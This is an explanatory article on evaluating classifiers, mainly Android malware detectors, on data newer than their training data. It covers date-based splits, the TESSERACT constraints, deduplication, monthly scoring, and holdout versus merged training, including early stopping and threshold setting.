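# Holdout and merged training in the time-based evaluation of classifiers under concept drift

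## What does a test score estimate when the data keep changing?

Time-based evaluation means testing a classifier on data newer than the data it was trained on. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam for an email, or malicious or benign for a mobile app. A learning algorithm derives the classifier's rules from examples whose correct class, or label, is already known. Most classifiers are then used on inputs that did not exist when training ended. If the inputs have changed since then, a test on old data can overestimate how well the classifier will perform in use.

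Android malware detection is a clear example of the problem because malware writers have a strong incentive to keep changing their apps. A common kind of detector reads an app's installation file without running the app. It records which permissions the app requests and which system functions it calls as a list of zeros and ones, the app's features. Alam, Bhusal and Rastogi (2024) used two datasets of such features in *Revisiting Static Feature-Based Android Malware Detection*. The one they call Drebin has about 100,000 apps from 2019 to 2021, with 16,978 features each. The other, APIGraph, has about 320,000 apps from 2012 to 2018, with only 1,159 features each because it groups similar system functions together.

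Alam and colleagues split each collection into three parts by date. The first year is training data, from which the algorithm learns its rules. The next six months are validation data, used to choose the hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training starts, such as the depth of a decision tree. The researchers tried 200 combinations of settings for each method and kept the one that did best on the validation data. Everything later is test data, used for the final score. The test data must play no part in choosing the settings, because the best of 200 combinations owes some of its score to luck on the data used to choose it. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) lists tuning on the test data among the common causes of over-optimistic results and recommends a separate validation set.

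### Counting errors when malware is rare

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 apps, of which 1,000 are malicious.

| | Flagged as malware | Passed as benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious apps | 480 | 520 | 1,000 |
| Benign apps | 36 | 8,964 | 9,000 |

The false negative rate is the share of malicious apps that the detector misses, here 520 of 1,000, or 52%. The false positive rate is the share of benign apps that it flags, here 36 of 9,000, or 0.4%. The numbers in the table are invented, but the two rates are close to the averages Alam and colleagues measured for XGBoost on Drebin after removing duplicate apps. XGBoost is a method that adds up the outputs of many decision trees.

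Accuracy, the share of all apps labeled correctly, is 94.4%, even though the detector misses more than half the malware. Accuracy is high because 90% of the apps are benign. A program that called every app benign would reach 90% accuracy without detecting any malware.

Researchers in this field therefore prefer F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged apps that really are malicious (480 of 516, or 93%), and recall is the share of malicious apps that the detector flags (48%). F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either of them is low:

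$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} = \frac{960}{960 + 36 + 520} \approx 63\%$$

Here TP is the number of malicious apps caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. The formula does not include the 8,964 benign apps correctly labeled benign, and the program that calls everything benign gets an F1 of zero. Published figures are often means of monthly F1 scores, which can differ from the F1 of the pooled counts.

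The assumption that 10% of apps are malicious is a convention. In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) collected estimates for Android ranging from about 6%, in one company's telemetry, to 16.3%, in a 2023 analysis of the AndroZoo app archive. They chose 10% as a rough average and warned against treating it as a universal benchmark. The choice affects the scores. A detector that misses 10% of malware and wrongly flags 1% of benign apps has an F1 of about 87.5% if 6% of apps are malicious, and about 92% if 16.3% are.

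### What can change from month to month

Some notation makes the rest easier to state. Write $P_t$ for the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ in month $t$, that is, how common each combination of features and label is among that month's apps. Write $e_t(h)$ for the error of a model $h$ in that month: the probability that $h$ gives the wrong label to an app drawn from $P_t$. With $\pi_t$ for the share of malware in the month,

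$$e_t(h) = \pi_t \cdot FNR_t(h) + (1-\pi_t)\cdot FPR_t(h)$$

For the table above, this gives an error rate of 0.1 × 0.52 + 0.9 × 0.004 = 0.0556, which corresponds to the 94.4% accuracy. If a study reports F1, $e_t(h)$ can instead be one minus the F1 for month $t$.

Concept drift occurs when $P_t$ differs between two points in time. That is the broad definition which Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, adopt in their review of the field. Usage varies, though. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, reserve the term for a change in the link between input and label, while security researchers mostly apply it to every kind of change. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending TRANSCEND*, follow the security custom, and distinguish three kinds of change with an example of each:

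- The inputs change, $P(x)$. Certain system calls become more or less frequent among apps, perhaps because a new version of Android offers different ones.
- The class shares change, $P(y)$. Malware becomes more prevalent, so that a larger part of what the detector sees is malicious.
- The link from input to label changes, $P(y \mid x)$. A new malware family appears whose recorded features look just like those of benign apps, so a combination of features that used to mean "benign" no longer does.

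These changes are hard to separate in practice, partly because the same joint distribution factors in two ways, as $P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$ and as $P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$, so a change in one factor usually changes others. For example, suppose a pattern of permissions occurs in 40% of malicious apps and 1% of benign ones. If 10% of apps are malicious, an app with this pattern has about an 82% probability of being malware. If the malware share falls to 5%, the probability drops to about 68%, even though neither malicious nor benign apps have changed their behaviour. The pattern also becomes rarer, falling from 4.9% of all apps to just under 3%.

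The sources disagree on what kind of drift a new malware family causes. *Optimized Deep Learning Models for Malware Detection under Concept Drift* (2023) treats it as a change in the inputs and holds that malware drift affects nothing else. For Barbero and colleagues, it can be a change in the link between inputs and labels. The answer depends largely on what the features record. A family with a new combination of permissions adds new inputs, whereas a family with the same feature values as a torch app changes how likely an existing input is to be malware.

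Measurements have not settled the matter. In *ADAPT*, Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) computed two distances between the training data and each month of the first test year, one meant to capture change in the inputs and the other change in the link. Both distances grew over the year on Drebin and APIGraph. But the second compares the internal features of a trained neural network, which can shift when only the inputs have changed, so on its own it is weak evidence that the link changed. The broad definition is enough for testing a classifier, because what matters there is whether $e_t(h)$ changes, whatever the cause.

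When the data change, a classifier's error stays the same if its rules still hold for the new apps. In malware detection, however, the error often rises fast. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a classifier on one year of apps, and its F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.76 after six months on new ones.

### One fixed model, or a procedure for making models

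A test score can estimate the performance of a particular fixed model $h$, or of a procedure, such as "train on everything available, then deploy". The procedure would produce a different model on different data.

In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) consider data that do not drift and distinguish the error of the model fitted to the training set at hand from the average error of the same fitting method over many training sets of the same size. They note that someone deploying a specific model cares most about that model's error, while a researcher comparing methods may want the average. Cross-validation holds out each part of the data in turn, trains on the rest and averages the resulting errors. For ordinary linear regression, they prove that this estimates the method's average error better than it estimates the fitted model's error, and they show that the same holds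 for a simple split into training and test data.

The two quantities can be very different under drift, when the date of the data matters. They are often close without it, since every training set then comes from the same source. Let $h_i$ be the model trained on all data up to period $i$. Holzinger and Colletti arrange the results of such models in a grid, where the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the performance of $h_i$ on data from period $j$. Reading along a row into later periods shows how a single fixed model performs as it ages. Reading diagonally, from $h_1$ in period 2 to $h_2$ in period 3 to $h_3$ in period 4, shows how the procedure performs when the model is retrained each period and tested on the next.

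Chen and colleagues report that, on APIGraph, a single classifier that was not retrained missed 38% of malware on average over seven years. When analysts labelled 200 new apps a month for retraining, the best earlier method of choosing those apps reduced this to 14%, and their own method reduced it to 9%. Their method also changed the kind of model, so retraining does not account for the whole drop from 38% to 9%. Still, the 38% would be a badly wrong forecast for a detector with monthly updates, as would the 14% for a detector that nobody maintains.

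### The deployment target

For an organisation that means to train on all it has and then put the result to work, the quantity of interest is the deployment target: the performance, over a stated future period, of the model that it would really put into use. Suppose it trains once, at a cut-off $c$, and leaves the model alone for $L$ months. Write $D_c$ for the labelled examples it holds at that point and $A$ for the whole training procedure, so that $h_c = A(D_c)$. In terms of error, the target is

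$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} e_{c+k}(h_c)$$

If it retrains along the way, the model in each term becomes the newest one in service that month. The target has no definite value until somebody states four things:

- The cut-off, the date after which all data belong to the test period. The same procedure can do well from one starting month and poorly from another, because the changes that follow differ.
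- The labels available by the cut-off. An app that arrived in December may have no trustworthy label until spring. *ADAPT* blames queues for automated analysis and a shortage of human analysts. An experiment that trains on every December app as soon as the month ends therefore assumes a supply of labels that the organisation may not have.
- The retraining schedule: never, monthly, or whenever performance drops, and with how many new labels each time.
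- The length of use. An average over one month and an average over five years are different targets even for the same model.

A test score depends on how long the model is assumed to stay in use, which is easy to overlook. Alam and colleagues test on 18 months of data from Drebin and five and a half years from APIGraph. For a model trained once, the APIGraph score is an average over all 66 months, so it is relevant to an operator who plans to leave a detector unchanged from 2013 to 2018, which few would do. An average can also hide a month of very poor performance, so *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of data that change over time, reports the worst period alongside the mean.

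A fully stated target might be the mean monthly F1, from January to June 2021, of an XGBoost model trained on every app with a reliable label by the end of December 2020 and not updated afterwards. An evaluator cannot observe this figure for a future deployment and can only estimate it by placing the cut-off in the past and withholding later data until testing. The estimate is informative to the extent that the tested model resembles the one that would have been deployed at that cut-off, and that past drift resembles future drift.

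The validation months complicate this resemblance because they fall between the training data and the test data. In holdout training, the evaluator trains the model on the training period alone and uses the validation period only to choose its settings. In merged training, the evaluator chooses the settings the same way, then trains a new model on both periods and tests that one. On Drebin, validation runs from January to June 2020, so the holdout model's training data end in December 2019, six months before testing begins in July. Alam and colleagues consider this delay unrealistic because an operator would normally retrain on more recent data, and they think merged training gives a fairer estimate of how a model trained once would perform.

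## How are training, validation and test periods cut from dated data?

Holdout and merged training start from the same three periods, so a mistake in cutting those periods distorts both scores. The evaluator dates every example, sorts them by date, groups them by month and draws two boundaries, one between training and validation and one between validation and test. Difficulties arise over what the date means, which examples go into each month and where the boundaries fall.

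### Which date to use

An Android app has at least two dates. The creation date, stored in the app's file, records when someone last changed the code. The publication date is when an app store made that version available. Users can install an app only after publication, so the publication date better indicates which apps a detector would have had to classify in a given month.

Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT*, tested how much the choice of date matters. They trained five malware detectors on apps from 2016 and tested them on apps from 2017 and 2018. They sorted the same collection first by creation date and then by the date the AndroZoo archive downloaded each app, a median of five days after publication for Google Play. The detectors' performance was stable with creation dates, but all five deteriorated more during 2017 and the first half of 2018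 with download dates.

Creation dates also make a dataset depend on when researchers collect it. AndroZoo keeps receiving malware with creation dates several years in the past. Chow and colleagues found that malware dated 2014 to 2018 had a different mix of families when they sampled it from the 2025 archive than when they sampled only from what the archive held shortly after those years.

The right date to sort by depends on how examples enter the dataset. *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (2026) uses only trials that have ended. The original plan was to sort them by start date, but then the latest periods would have contained mostly short, small trials, because longer ones that began at the same time were still running. Sorting by completion date made the three periods more alike.

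Software can also misread a correct date. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (2026), a study of attacks on computer networks, uses traffic recorded over ten days. The default date parser read the month before the day, so the ten days appeared as two, which would have made every split by time wrong. Counting the examples per day or month before splitting reveals such errors.

### Three rules for the split

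Malware researchers mostly follow three constraints from *TESSERACT*. Kan and colleagues label them C1 to C3:

- **C1, temporal training consistency.** Every training example must be strictly older than every test example. This stops the learning algorithm from using malware families that appeared only after the cut-off.
- **C2, consistent time windows for both classes.** Within each test month, the malicious and the benign apps must both come from that month, and the same should hold for the training period. If the benign apps are newer, for example, a classifier can separate the classes by looking for recently introduced Android functions, without learning anything about malice.
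- **C3, a realistic share of malware in the test data.** Too much malware raises precision, and with it F1, even though the detector is no better. One detector in the study, trained on 90% malware, had an F1 of 0.39 when 10% of the test apps were malicious and 0.80 when 90% were.

Breaking C2 by taking benign apps and malware from different years can bias a score in either direction. Kan and colleagues found that this mismatch lowered a linear detector's F1 from 0.47 in the realistic setting to 0.30. In the 2019 study they extended, it raised the same detector's F1 from 0.58 to 0.77.

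To satisfy C3, researchers usually discard benign apps at random until malware reaches the chosen share. C3 applies only to the test data, so an evaluator may change the share in the training data if that makes a better detector. Kan and colleagues kept malware at between 8% and 12% of the apps in every month. They also left out apps that one to three antivirus programs had flagged, about 9% of the archive, because the correct label was uncertain. A deployed detector has to judge those apps too, so the test is probably somewhat easier than real use.

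The periods have no set length. Kan and colleagues trained on 2014 and tested on the following four years to observe long-term decay. Each test month needs enough malware for a stable score. If 100 of a month's 1,000 apps are malicious, a measured recall of 50% has a standard error of five percentage points, so small changes from month to month may be sampling noise.

The validation period needs its own boundary. When Kan and colleagues tuned the share of malware in the training data, they split the training year again under the same three constraints and used its last four months for validation. C1 allows both holdout and merged training, since the validation months come before the test months in either case. A paper can therefore meet all three constraints without making clear which kind of training produced its scores.

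The constraints are well known, but many researchers cite them without applying them. In *Impact of "TESSERACT"*, McFadden, Kan and colleagues (2024) counted 415 citations of the original work by September 2024. They list 27 papers that removed both time-related and class-share bias, 34 that removed only time-related bias and 17 that removed only class-share bias.

### Removing duplicates

Two apps with identical recorded features are duplicates to a classifier, even if their files differ, so it must give both the same answer. Copies within one period give a single app extra weight, so fifty copies in a test month count as fifty successes or fifty failures. When copies fall on both sides of a boundary between periods, the classifier can score higher by remembering the earlier ones.

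One way to remove duplicates while respecting dates is to sort all the data by date first, then keep the earliest copy of each app and delete the later ones. Keeping a random copy would sometimes remove an app from the training period even though the operator already had it by then. Identical apps with different labels need a separate decision, because no classifier can label both correctly, but deleting them excludes errors that would occur in use.

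Merged training makes the boundary between validation and test as important as the one between training and test. If an evaluator removes test apps that also occur in the training period but keeps those that also occur in the validation period, the merged model will have trained on some of the test apps, while the holdout model will not. Part of the merged model's advantage would then come from these duplicates.

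*Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes a "disjoint split", which keeps exact copies and highly similar examples from appearing in both training and test data. Near-duplicates are harder to define than exact copies because the evaluator has to choose a similarity threshold, and a strict one may remove the ordinary variants of known malware that a detector is supposed to catch.

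Repeats belong in the test if it is meant to estimate the share of all scanned files that a detector labels correctly, because a detector in use scans popular apps many times. They should be deleted if the test is meant to estimate performance on apps the detector has not seen before.

### Scoring each month separately

A single score for the whole test period can hide a decline, so Kan and colleagues compute one score for each month from that month's apps alone. They advise against relying on cumulative scores, which pool all the months so far and smooth out a drop. To compare detectors, they summarise the monthly scores as the area under time, or AUT:

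$$AUT(P,N) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{P_{k+1}+P_k}{2}$$

Here $P_k$ is the score in test month $k$, usually F1, and $N$ is the number of months. The formula averages the scores of each pair of neighbouring months and then averages those results. If a detector's F1 is 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40 over four months, the pair averages are 0.85, 0.75 and 0.55, and the AUT is 2.15 / 3, or about 0.72. The ordinary mean is 0.70 because it weights all months equally, while the AUT gives the first and last months half the weight of the others. This makes little difference over several years.

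Kan and colleagues present AUT as a measure of robustness to decay, but it mainly measures a detector's average score. A detector whose monthly scores rose from 0.40 to 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 would have an AUT of 0.72, the same as one whose scores fell through those values in reverse order. AUT also doesn't weight months by the number of apps they contain.

Which detector scores higher can depend on the length of the test. Kan and colleagues measured the AUT of the linear Drebin detector and of DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features. DeepDrebin was ahead over the first 24 months, 0.64 to 0.61, but the linear detector was slightly ahead over the full 48 months, 0.50 to 0.49. The linear detector's 48-month figure also includes a fall from 0.75 in the first three months to 0.14 in the last three.

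### What a random split hides

The older practice is to shuffle all the examples and test on a random subset. In ten-fold cross-validation on shuffled data, the two detectors in the *TESSERACT* study scored an F1 of 0.85 and 0.84, far above their AUTs of 0.50 and 0.49. A random split usually puts at least one member of every malware family into the training data, which makes related malware easy to recognise, whereas in real use new families arrive with no labelled examples.

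*The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* isolates this effect with an extra experiment. The study trains three kinds of model to sort network traffic into 15 classes, one for benign traffic and 14 for types of attack. It reports macro-F1, the unweighted mean of the per-class F1 scores. A random split gave about 0.8 for all three models, and a single cut by date gave about 0.02. The extra experiment cut each class by date separately, training on its earliest 60% and testing on the rest, and the score returned to about 0.8.

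Gradual change within known attack types therefore explains very little of the collapse. Seven attack types occurred only after the single cut, so the models had no training examples of them and could not predict them. The organisers of the recordings ran different attacks on different days, so the cut separated the attack types more cleanly than it would in ordinary traffic. The 0.02 is best read as a result for unknown attacks, and the 0.8 as a result for known ones.

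In other fields, the gap between random and dated splits can be small, and it can vary with the date. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) tests three models that predict whether people will click on an advertisement. It measures them by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen click above a randomly chosen non-click. At one cut-off, every model scored about 0.014 higher on the random split than on the dated split. At another, the difference was less than 0.001 in either direction. A single comparison therefore cannot show how much a random split overstates performance in general.

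Random splits can also mislead researchers about which model is best. In *TEMPEST* (2026), a study that identifies drivers from vehicle data, four models exceeded 99.8% accuracy on a random split of one dataset but ranged from 33% to 91% on a chronological split of the same data. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026), which predicts a quantity rather than a class, found that the ranking of two families of models reversed when the split changed from random to chronological.

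In *Avast-CTU Public CAPE Dataset*, Bošanský, Kouba and colleagues (2022) trained models to assign malicious Windows files to ten families. A model that used only the files' static properties scored well above 95% on a random split, but at best about 63% on files from August 2019 onwards. But a second model, which also used records of what the files did when run, reached 94.5% on the same later files. These scores don't measure how well the models tell malware from benign software.

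### One cut-off or many

A dated split still depends on where the cut falls. *Wild-Time*, the benchmark by Yao and colleagues, offers two evaluation designs for its six tasks, which include classifying news headlines, satellite images and hospital records. In Eval-Fix, the evaluator chooses one cut-off, trains on the data before it and tests on all later periods. In Eval-Stream, the evaluator stops at each period in turn, tests the current model on the next few periods and averages the results. These test periods span three years for headlines and ten for yearbook photographs.

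For Eval-Fix, the benchmark's main design, Yao and colleagues tried cut-off dates that put between 40% and 80% of the data before the split. They ran ordinary training on each split and kept the one with the largest gap between accuracy on the earlier periods and accuracy on the later ones, so the cut-offs are not typical dates. They had also included only datasets with a substantial drop in accuracy.

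This makes the published drops larger than an operator should expect from a cut-off chosen in advance. Suppose four possible cut-offs produce drops of 4, 6, 7 and 12 points. The average is 7.25, but the published figure would be 12. Some of the 12 may also be due to chance, since the largest of several noisy measurements tends to be too large. Searching for a hard test is a reasonable way to challenge new methods, but it gives a poor estimate of deployed accuracy because the evaluator has used the test results to choose the test.

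The drops Yao and colleagues report range from 4 points for satellite images to 18 for yearbook photographs. To check whether the later examples were simply harder, they trained models on data from all periods and tested them on the same later examples. Accuracy on headlines rose from 70.4% to 78.1%, as it should if drift caused the drop. Accuracy in predicting whether patients would return to hospital fell from 61.3% to 57.2%. They conclude that difficulty does not explain the drops on any task, but the hospital result does not support that.

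Researchers can vary the training years to make results less dependent on one date. *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Drift in ML-Based Android Malware Detection* (Sabbah, Jarrar and colleagues, 2025) uses one design that trains on a single year and tests on others, and another that adds a year to the training data at each step. Chow and colleagues, who call this dependence on one date "temporal luck", train on each year, test on the next, and report the mean and standard deviation of the resulting AUTs. On one dataset, the linear Drebin detector beat DeepDrebin by 0.79 to 0.52 when the test year was 2017 but lost by 0.64 to 0.82 when it was 2018.

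### Same rules, same years, different scores

Even averaging over cut-offs does not make results from different datasets comparable. Chow and colleagues ran five detectors on two Android datasets that both satisfy the *TESSERACT* constraints. These were APIGraph, restricted to 2014–2018, and Transcendent, which covers the same years and which Barbero and colleagues had used. The table gives the mean AUT over four tests, each of which trained the detectors on one year and tested them on the next.

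| Detector | APIGraph | Transcendent |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin (linear) | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| MalScan (uses the app's network of function calls) | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| RAMDA (neural network, different features) | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| HCC (the method of Chen and colleagues) | 0.90 | 0.71 |

Every detector's average score was 0.16 to 0.21 higher on APIGraph. These averages cover 20 separate comparisons, and Transcendent gave the higher score in only one.

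The sources of the apps are a likely reason. Almost all the benign apps in APIGraph come from Google Play, while 82% of its malware comes from VirusShare, a malware collection. In Transcendent, about half the malware is from Google Play. A classifier trained on APIGraph can thus raise its score by learning where an app came from. Chow and colleagues trained the Drebin detector on new samples, with benign apps from Google Play and malware from other stores. Its F1 was 0.90 on test data with the same sources, but 0.08 when they swapped the sources in the test data.

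That experiment ignored dates, so it shows how strong the effect can be but not how much of the gap between the two datasets it explains. The datasets also differ in how many antivirus programs must flag an app before it counts as malware: 15 for APIGraph and 4 for Transcendent. The higher threshold tends to select malware from particular sources, such as VirusShare. The datasets also date apps differently, but the dates mostly agree, so this probably explains little of the gap.

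Chow and colleagues then built a new dataset from Google Play alone, using publication dates from 2021 to 2023. They stopped at 2023 because antivirus verdicts tend to settle within a year. The five detectors' mean AUTs ranged from 0.30 to 0.59. Four scored clearly lower than on either older dataset, while MalScan, at 0.57, roughly matched its result on Transcendent. The datasets also cover different years, so better sampling may not fully explain the four decreases. Chow and colleagues kept malware at 10% for consistency but doubt that this share is still realistic.

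A comparison of holdout and merged training must use scores from the same dataset and cut-off, because score differences of 0.16 or more between datasets could easily hide the effect of a few extra months of training data.

### Pretrained models that have seen later data

C1 compares only the dates of the examples in the dataset, but many classifiers now also contain a model pretrained on a large body of text or code, which may include data from after the cut-off. In an early example, Yao and colleagues' *Wild-Time* classified headlines from 2012 to 2018 with DistilBERT, a pretrained language model released in 2019. The labelled training headlines all came before the cut-off, but the text used to pretrain DistilBERT may have covered events from the test years.

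The same can happen with malware. Sabbah and colleagues gave two large language models a few labelled examples and asked them to classify Android apps from 2008 to 2020 in yearly tests. The models' training text may well have included public analyses of the same malware, in which case the tests partly measure memory.

Telling a language model to ignore later knowledge does not reliably stop it from using that knowledge. *ExAnte* (2025) tests whether language models can answer as if it were an earlier date. In one set of results, GPT-4o used later information in about 87% of cases when given a simple prompt. Claude models still did so often under stricter instructions. These models generated text, so the rates do not apply to a malware classifier.

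An evaluator also cannot always detect contamination from the scores. The usual check compares a model's accuracy on questions published before and after its training data end, and a drop suggests that the model had seen the earlier questions. *Test of Time* (2025) examined eight models on mathematics and physics questions spanning 26 months and found no such drop, but it argues that this does not by itself rule out contamination. The end date may also be uncertain. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the effective end of a model's training data often differs from the stated one.

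A more direct solution is to pretrain only on text from before the cut-off. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) pretrains a series of models this way, each with a different end date, and checks for leaks by asking them to name US presidents. The only correct answer about a president first elected or returned to office after a model's data ended came from the 2020 model, which named Donald Trump for the 2024 election. The paper attributes this to a preference for recent or famous presidents. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) repeated the check after further training and again found no leak. Such checks can catch leaks of famous facts but might miss a leaked malware report that few people have read.

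Old texts can also contain words added later. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions an earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, that still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google".

If no suitably dated pretrained model exists, an evaluator can move the test period to after the pretraining data ends, or compare pretrained models with different data end dates in the same system. Otherwise, both holdout and merged scores may be too high. The difference between them may also be too small, because the pretrained part may already contain some of what the classifier would have learned from the validation months.

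## What exactly do holdout training and merged training do?

Holdout and merged training use the same data and the same search for settings. They differ only in the last fit before the test. Alam and colleagues ran both on Drebin, where the steps are:

1. Sort the apps by date and split them. The training period has 45,489 apps from 2019, the validation period 20,137 from January to June 2020, and the test period 34,428 from July 2020 to December 2021.
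2. Draw 200 combinations of settings at random and train a model with each one on the 2019 apps.
3. Score all 200 models on the validation apps and keep the settings of the best one.
4. Fit the final model with those settings. Holdout training uses the 2019 apps alone. Merged training starts afresh on the 2019 and validation apps together, 65,626 in all.
5. Score the final model on each test month and average the results.

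In symbols, let $T$ be the training examples, $V$ the validation examples, $A_\lambda$ the training procedure with settings $\lambda$, and $\hat e_V(h)$ the error of model $h$ measured on $V$. Both methods choose the same settings from the set $\Lambda$ of combinations tried:

$$\lambda^* = \arg\min_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \hat e_V\big(A_\lambda(T)\big)$$

They then produce different models:

$$h_{\text{holdout}} = A_{\lambda^*}(T), \qquad h_{\text{merged}} = A_{\lambda^*}(T \cup V)$$

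Merging takes little extra compute, since it adds one slightly larger fit to the 200 that the search already needs. Alam and colleagues repeat step 4 with five random starting points and report the mean. In the deduplicated version of the data, they also delete every test app that matches an app in either earlier period, so the test set is the same for both models.

### Where the six-month gap comes from

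Chen and colleagues designed this split for detectors that learn from new apps every month. To choose settings, they trained on the first year and then simulated six months of updates, adding 50 newly labelled apps each month, for a total of 300, or 1.5% of the apps in the Drebin validation period. A detector updated this way has no six-month gap before the test, because it has learned from a few apps in the validation months.

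Alam and colleagues kept the same boundaries to make their results comparable, but they also applied them to detectors trained only once. The gap does exist for those detectors, and merged training closes it by extending the training data to June 2020.

Alam and colleagues argue for merging because the six-month delay can make an evaluation "unrealistic" if operators retrain before deployment. Some operators do tune, refit and then deploy, and they will use something like the merged model. But the delay is realistic for operators that deploy only the exact model they have checked on unseen apps, because they will use the holdout model.

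### What carries over to the merged model

The final fit uses the chosen settings, but the same setting can have a different effect on a larger dataset. For example, the XGBoost search includes an option to give malware extra weight, equal to the ratio of benign to malicious apps in the training data. If the option is on, the final fit recalculates this ratio, which is 9.02 for the 2019 apps and 8.99 for the merged data. The change is trivial here, but it would be larger if malware had become much more or less common during the validation months.

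The support vector machine separates the classes with a linear boundary, and its setting $C$ multiplies the total training error. Merging adds 44% more apps to that total, so the same $C$ puts more emphasis on fitting the data and less on keeping the model simple.

The list of features also stays fixed. Chen and colleagues selected Drebin's features by how much they varied, apparently among the 2019 apps, and used the same list for every later month. Alam and colleagues used the same dataset, so their merged model learns from apps of early 2020 but may have no feature for a system function that became common only that year. An operator rebuilding the detector in July 2020 could select the features again. Keeping the old list probably does little harm, since Chen and colleagues cite a study that found new features ineffective against drift.

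Merging adds the held-out data to the training set, so no labelled apps from before the cut-off are left for checking the new model before the test. The evaluator therefore can't reject an unlucky fit. A neural network's results can depend heavily on the random numbers it starts from. When Alam and colleagues trained Chen and colleagues' network five times with identical settings and monthly updates, its average F1 ranged from 68.65% to 79.26%. An evaluator using holdout training could keep the run that did best on the validation data, but one using merged training has to accept a single run or combine several.

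### Deciding when to stop training

A neural network learns over many full passes through the training data, called epochs, and the program updates the network after every small batch of examples. Training error usually keeps falling, while validation error falls at first and then rises as the network begins to memorise its training examples. With early stopping, the program measures validation error at intervals, saves a copy of the network whenever the error improves, and returns the best copy once improvement has stopped.

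In their textbook chapter *Regularization for Deep Learning*, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) describe early stopping as an efficient way to choose the training length, because a single run tries many lengths. The method also works for boosted trees. According to *Early Stopping*, a guide to Yggdrasil, a library of tree-based methods, the program checks the loss, a measure of error, on validation data as it adds trees.

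The drawback is that the classifier cannot learn from the validation data. The lecture slides *Introduction to Machine Learning* give a 2:1 split between training and validation data as an example, list the smaller training set as a weakness, and suggest including the validation data afterwards. In Drebin, the validation period contains 31% of the labelled apps from before the cut-off.

Early stopping doesn't work the same way for the merged fit, because the network is now training on the validation apps. Its error on those apps tends to keep falling even as the network gets worse on new ones. Goodfellow and colleagues describe two ways to use all the data anyway.

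One way is to retrain from scratch on all the data for as long as early stopping found best in the first run. But "as long" can mean the same number of epochs or the same number of updates. Suppose the best length on the 2019 apps, with batches of 1,024, was 100 epochs of 45 updates each, or 4,500 updates. An epoch on the merged data takes 65 updates, so keeping 100 epochs means 6,500 updates, while keeping 4,500 updates means only about 69 epochs. The textbook says there is no good way of knowing which to choose.

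Its mathematics does offer some guidance. For a simple linear model trained by small steps, stopping after $\tau$ updates has roughly the same effect as weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With learning rate $\epsilon$, which sets the size of each step, the strength of the equivalent penalty is

$$\alpha \approx \frac{1}{\tau\epsilon}$$

Going from 4,500 to 6,500 updates therefore weakens the penalty by about 31%. More data usually justifies a weaker penalty, because the model is less likely to memorise the examples. In the standard model of linear regression with a penalty on large weights, the ideal penalty relative to the average loss is inversely proportional to the number of examples. This favours keeping the number of epochs the same, provided the new examples come from the same source as the old ones, which is doubtful under drift.

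Researchers use both conventions. Alam and colleagues treat the number of epochs as an ordinary setting, choosing from 25 to 150 for their plain neural network, and list no early stopping. Their merged networks therefore keep the number of epochs and make more updates. Yao and colleagues fix the number of updates, at 6,000 for their headline classifier. The choice is different for XGBoost, because each round adds a tree built from most or all of the training data. Alam and colleagues choose between 100 and 400 rounds, and the merged model keeps the chosen number, although a larger dataset might support more.

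The choice does not always matter. For this dataset, Chen and colleagues train their network for 200 epochs and halve the learning rate every ten. After 100 epochs, the learning rate is about a thousandth of its starting value, so dropping the last 60 epochs would change little.

Goodfellow and colleagues' other method keeps the network that early stopping produced and continues training it on all the data. Training stops when the average loss on the validation examples falls below the training loss at the point where early stopping halted. This avoids retraining from scratch, but the validation loss may never fall that low, in which case training does not end. Drift makes that more likely if the validation apps are harder to fit than the older ones. A limit on the number of epochs ensures that training ends, but it is another setting to choose.

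Chen and colleagues also continue training an existing network in their monthly updates, but for a fixed 50 or 100 epochs and at 1% or 5% of the original learning rate. They could tune these settings because each simulated update was followed by another month of validation apps. A single merge at the cut-off has no later month to tune on.

### Setting the alarm threshold

Many detectors give each app a score between 0 and 1 and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose an operator accepts a false positive rate of 0.5%. With a holdout model, the operator can score the 18,109 benign validation apps and set the threshold so that about 90 of them exceed it.

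The same method fails after merging because the model has now trained on those benign apps and will tend to score them lower than new ones. A threshold based on their scores would be too low, and the detector would raise too many false alarms in use. Reusing the holdout model's threshold avoids this problem but assumes that a given score means the same thing in both models.

Calibration has the same weakness. A calibrated detector's scores can be read as probabilities, so about 80% of the apps it scores at 0.8 are malicious. Chen and colleagues used logistic regression to calibrate the scores of one of the support vector machines in their comparison. Logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve that turns scores into probabilities. Fitting this curve reliably requires labelled examples that the model has not trained on.

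A fixed threshold, such as the 0.5 that Chen and colleagues use for their own network, needs no extra data. However, it does not hold the false positive rate constant, so a merged model may catch more malware partly because it flags more apps overall. Reporting both error rates, as Alam and colleagues do, reveals such a shift.

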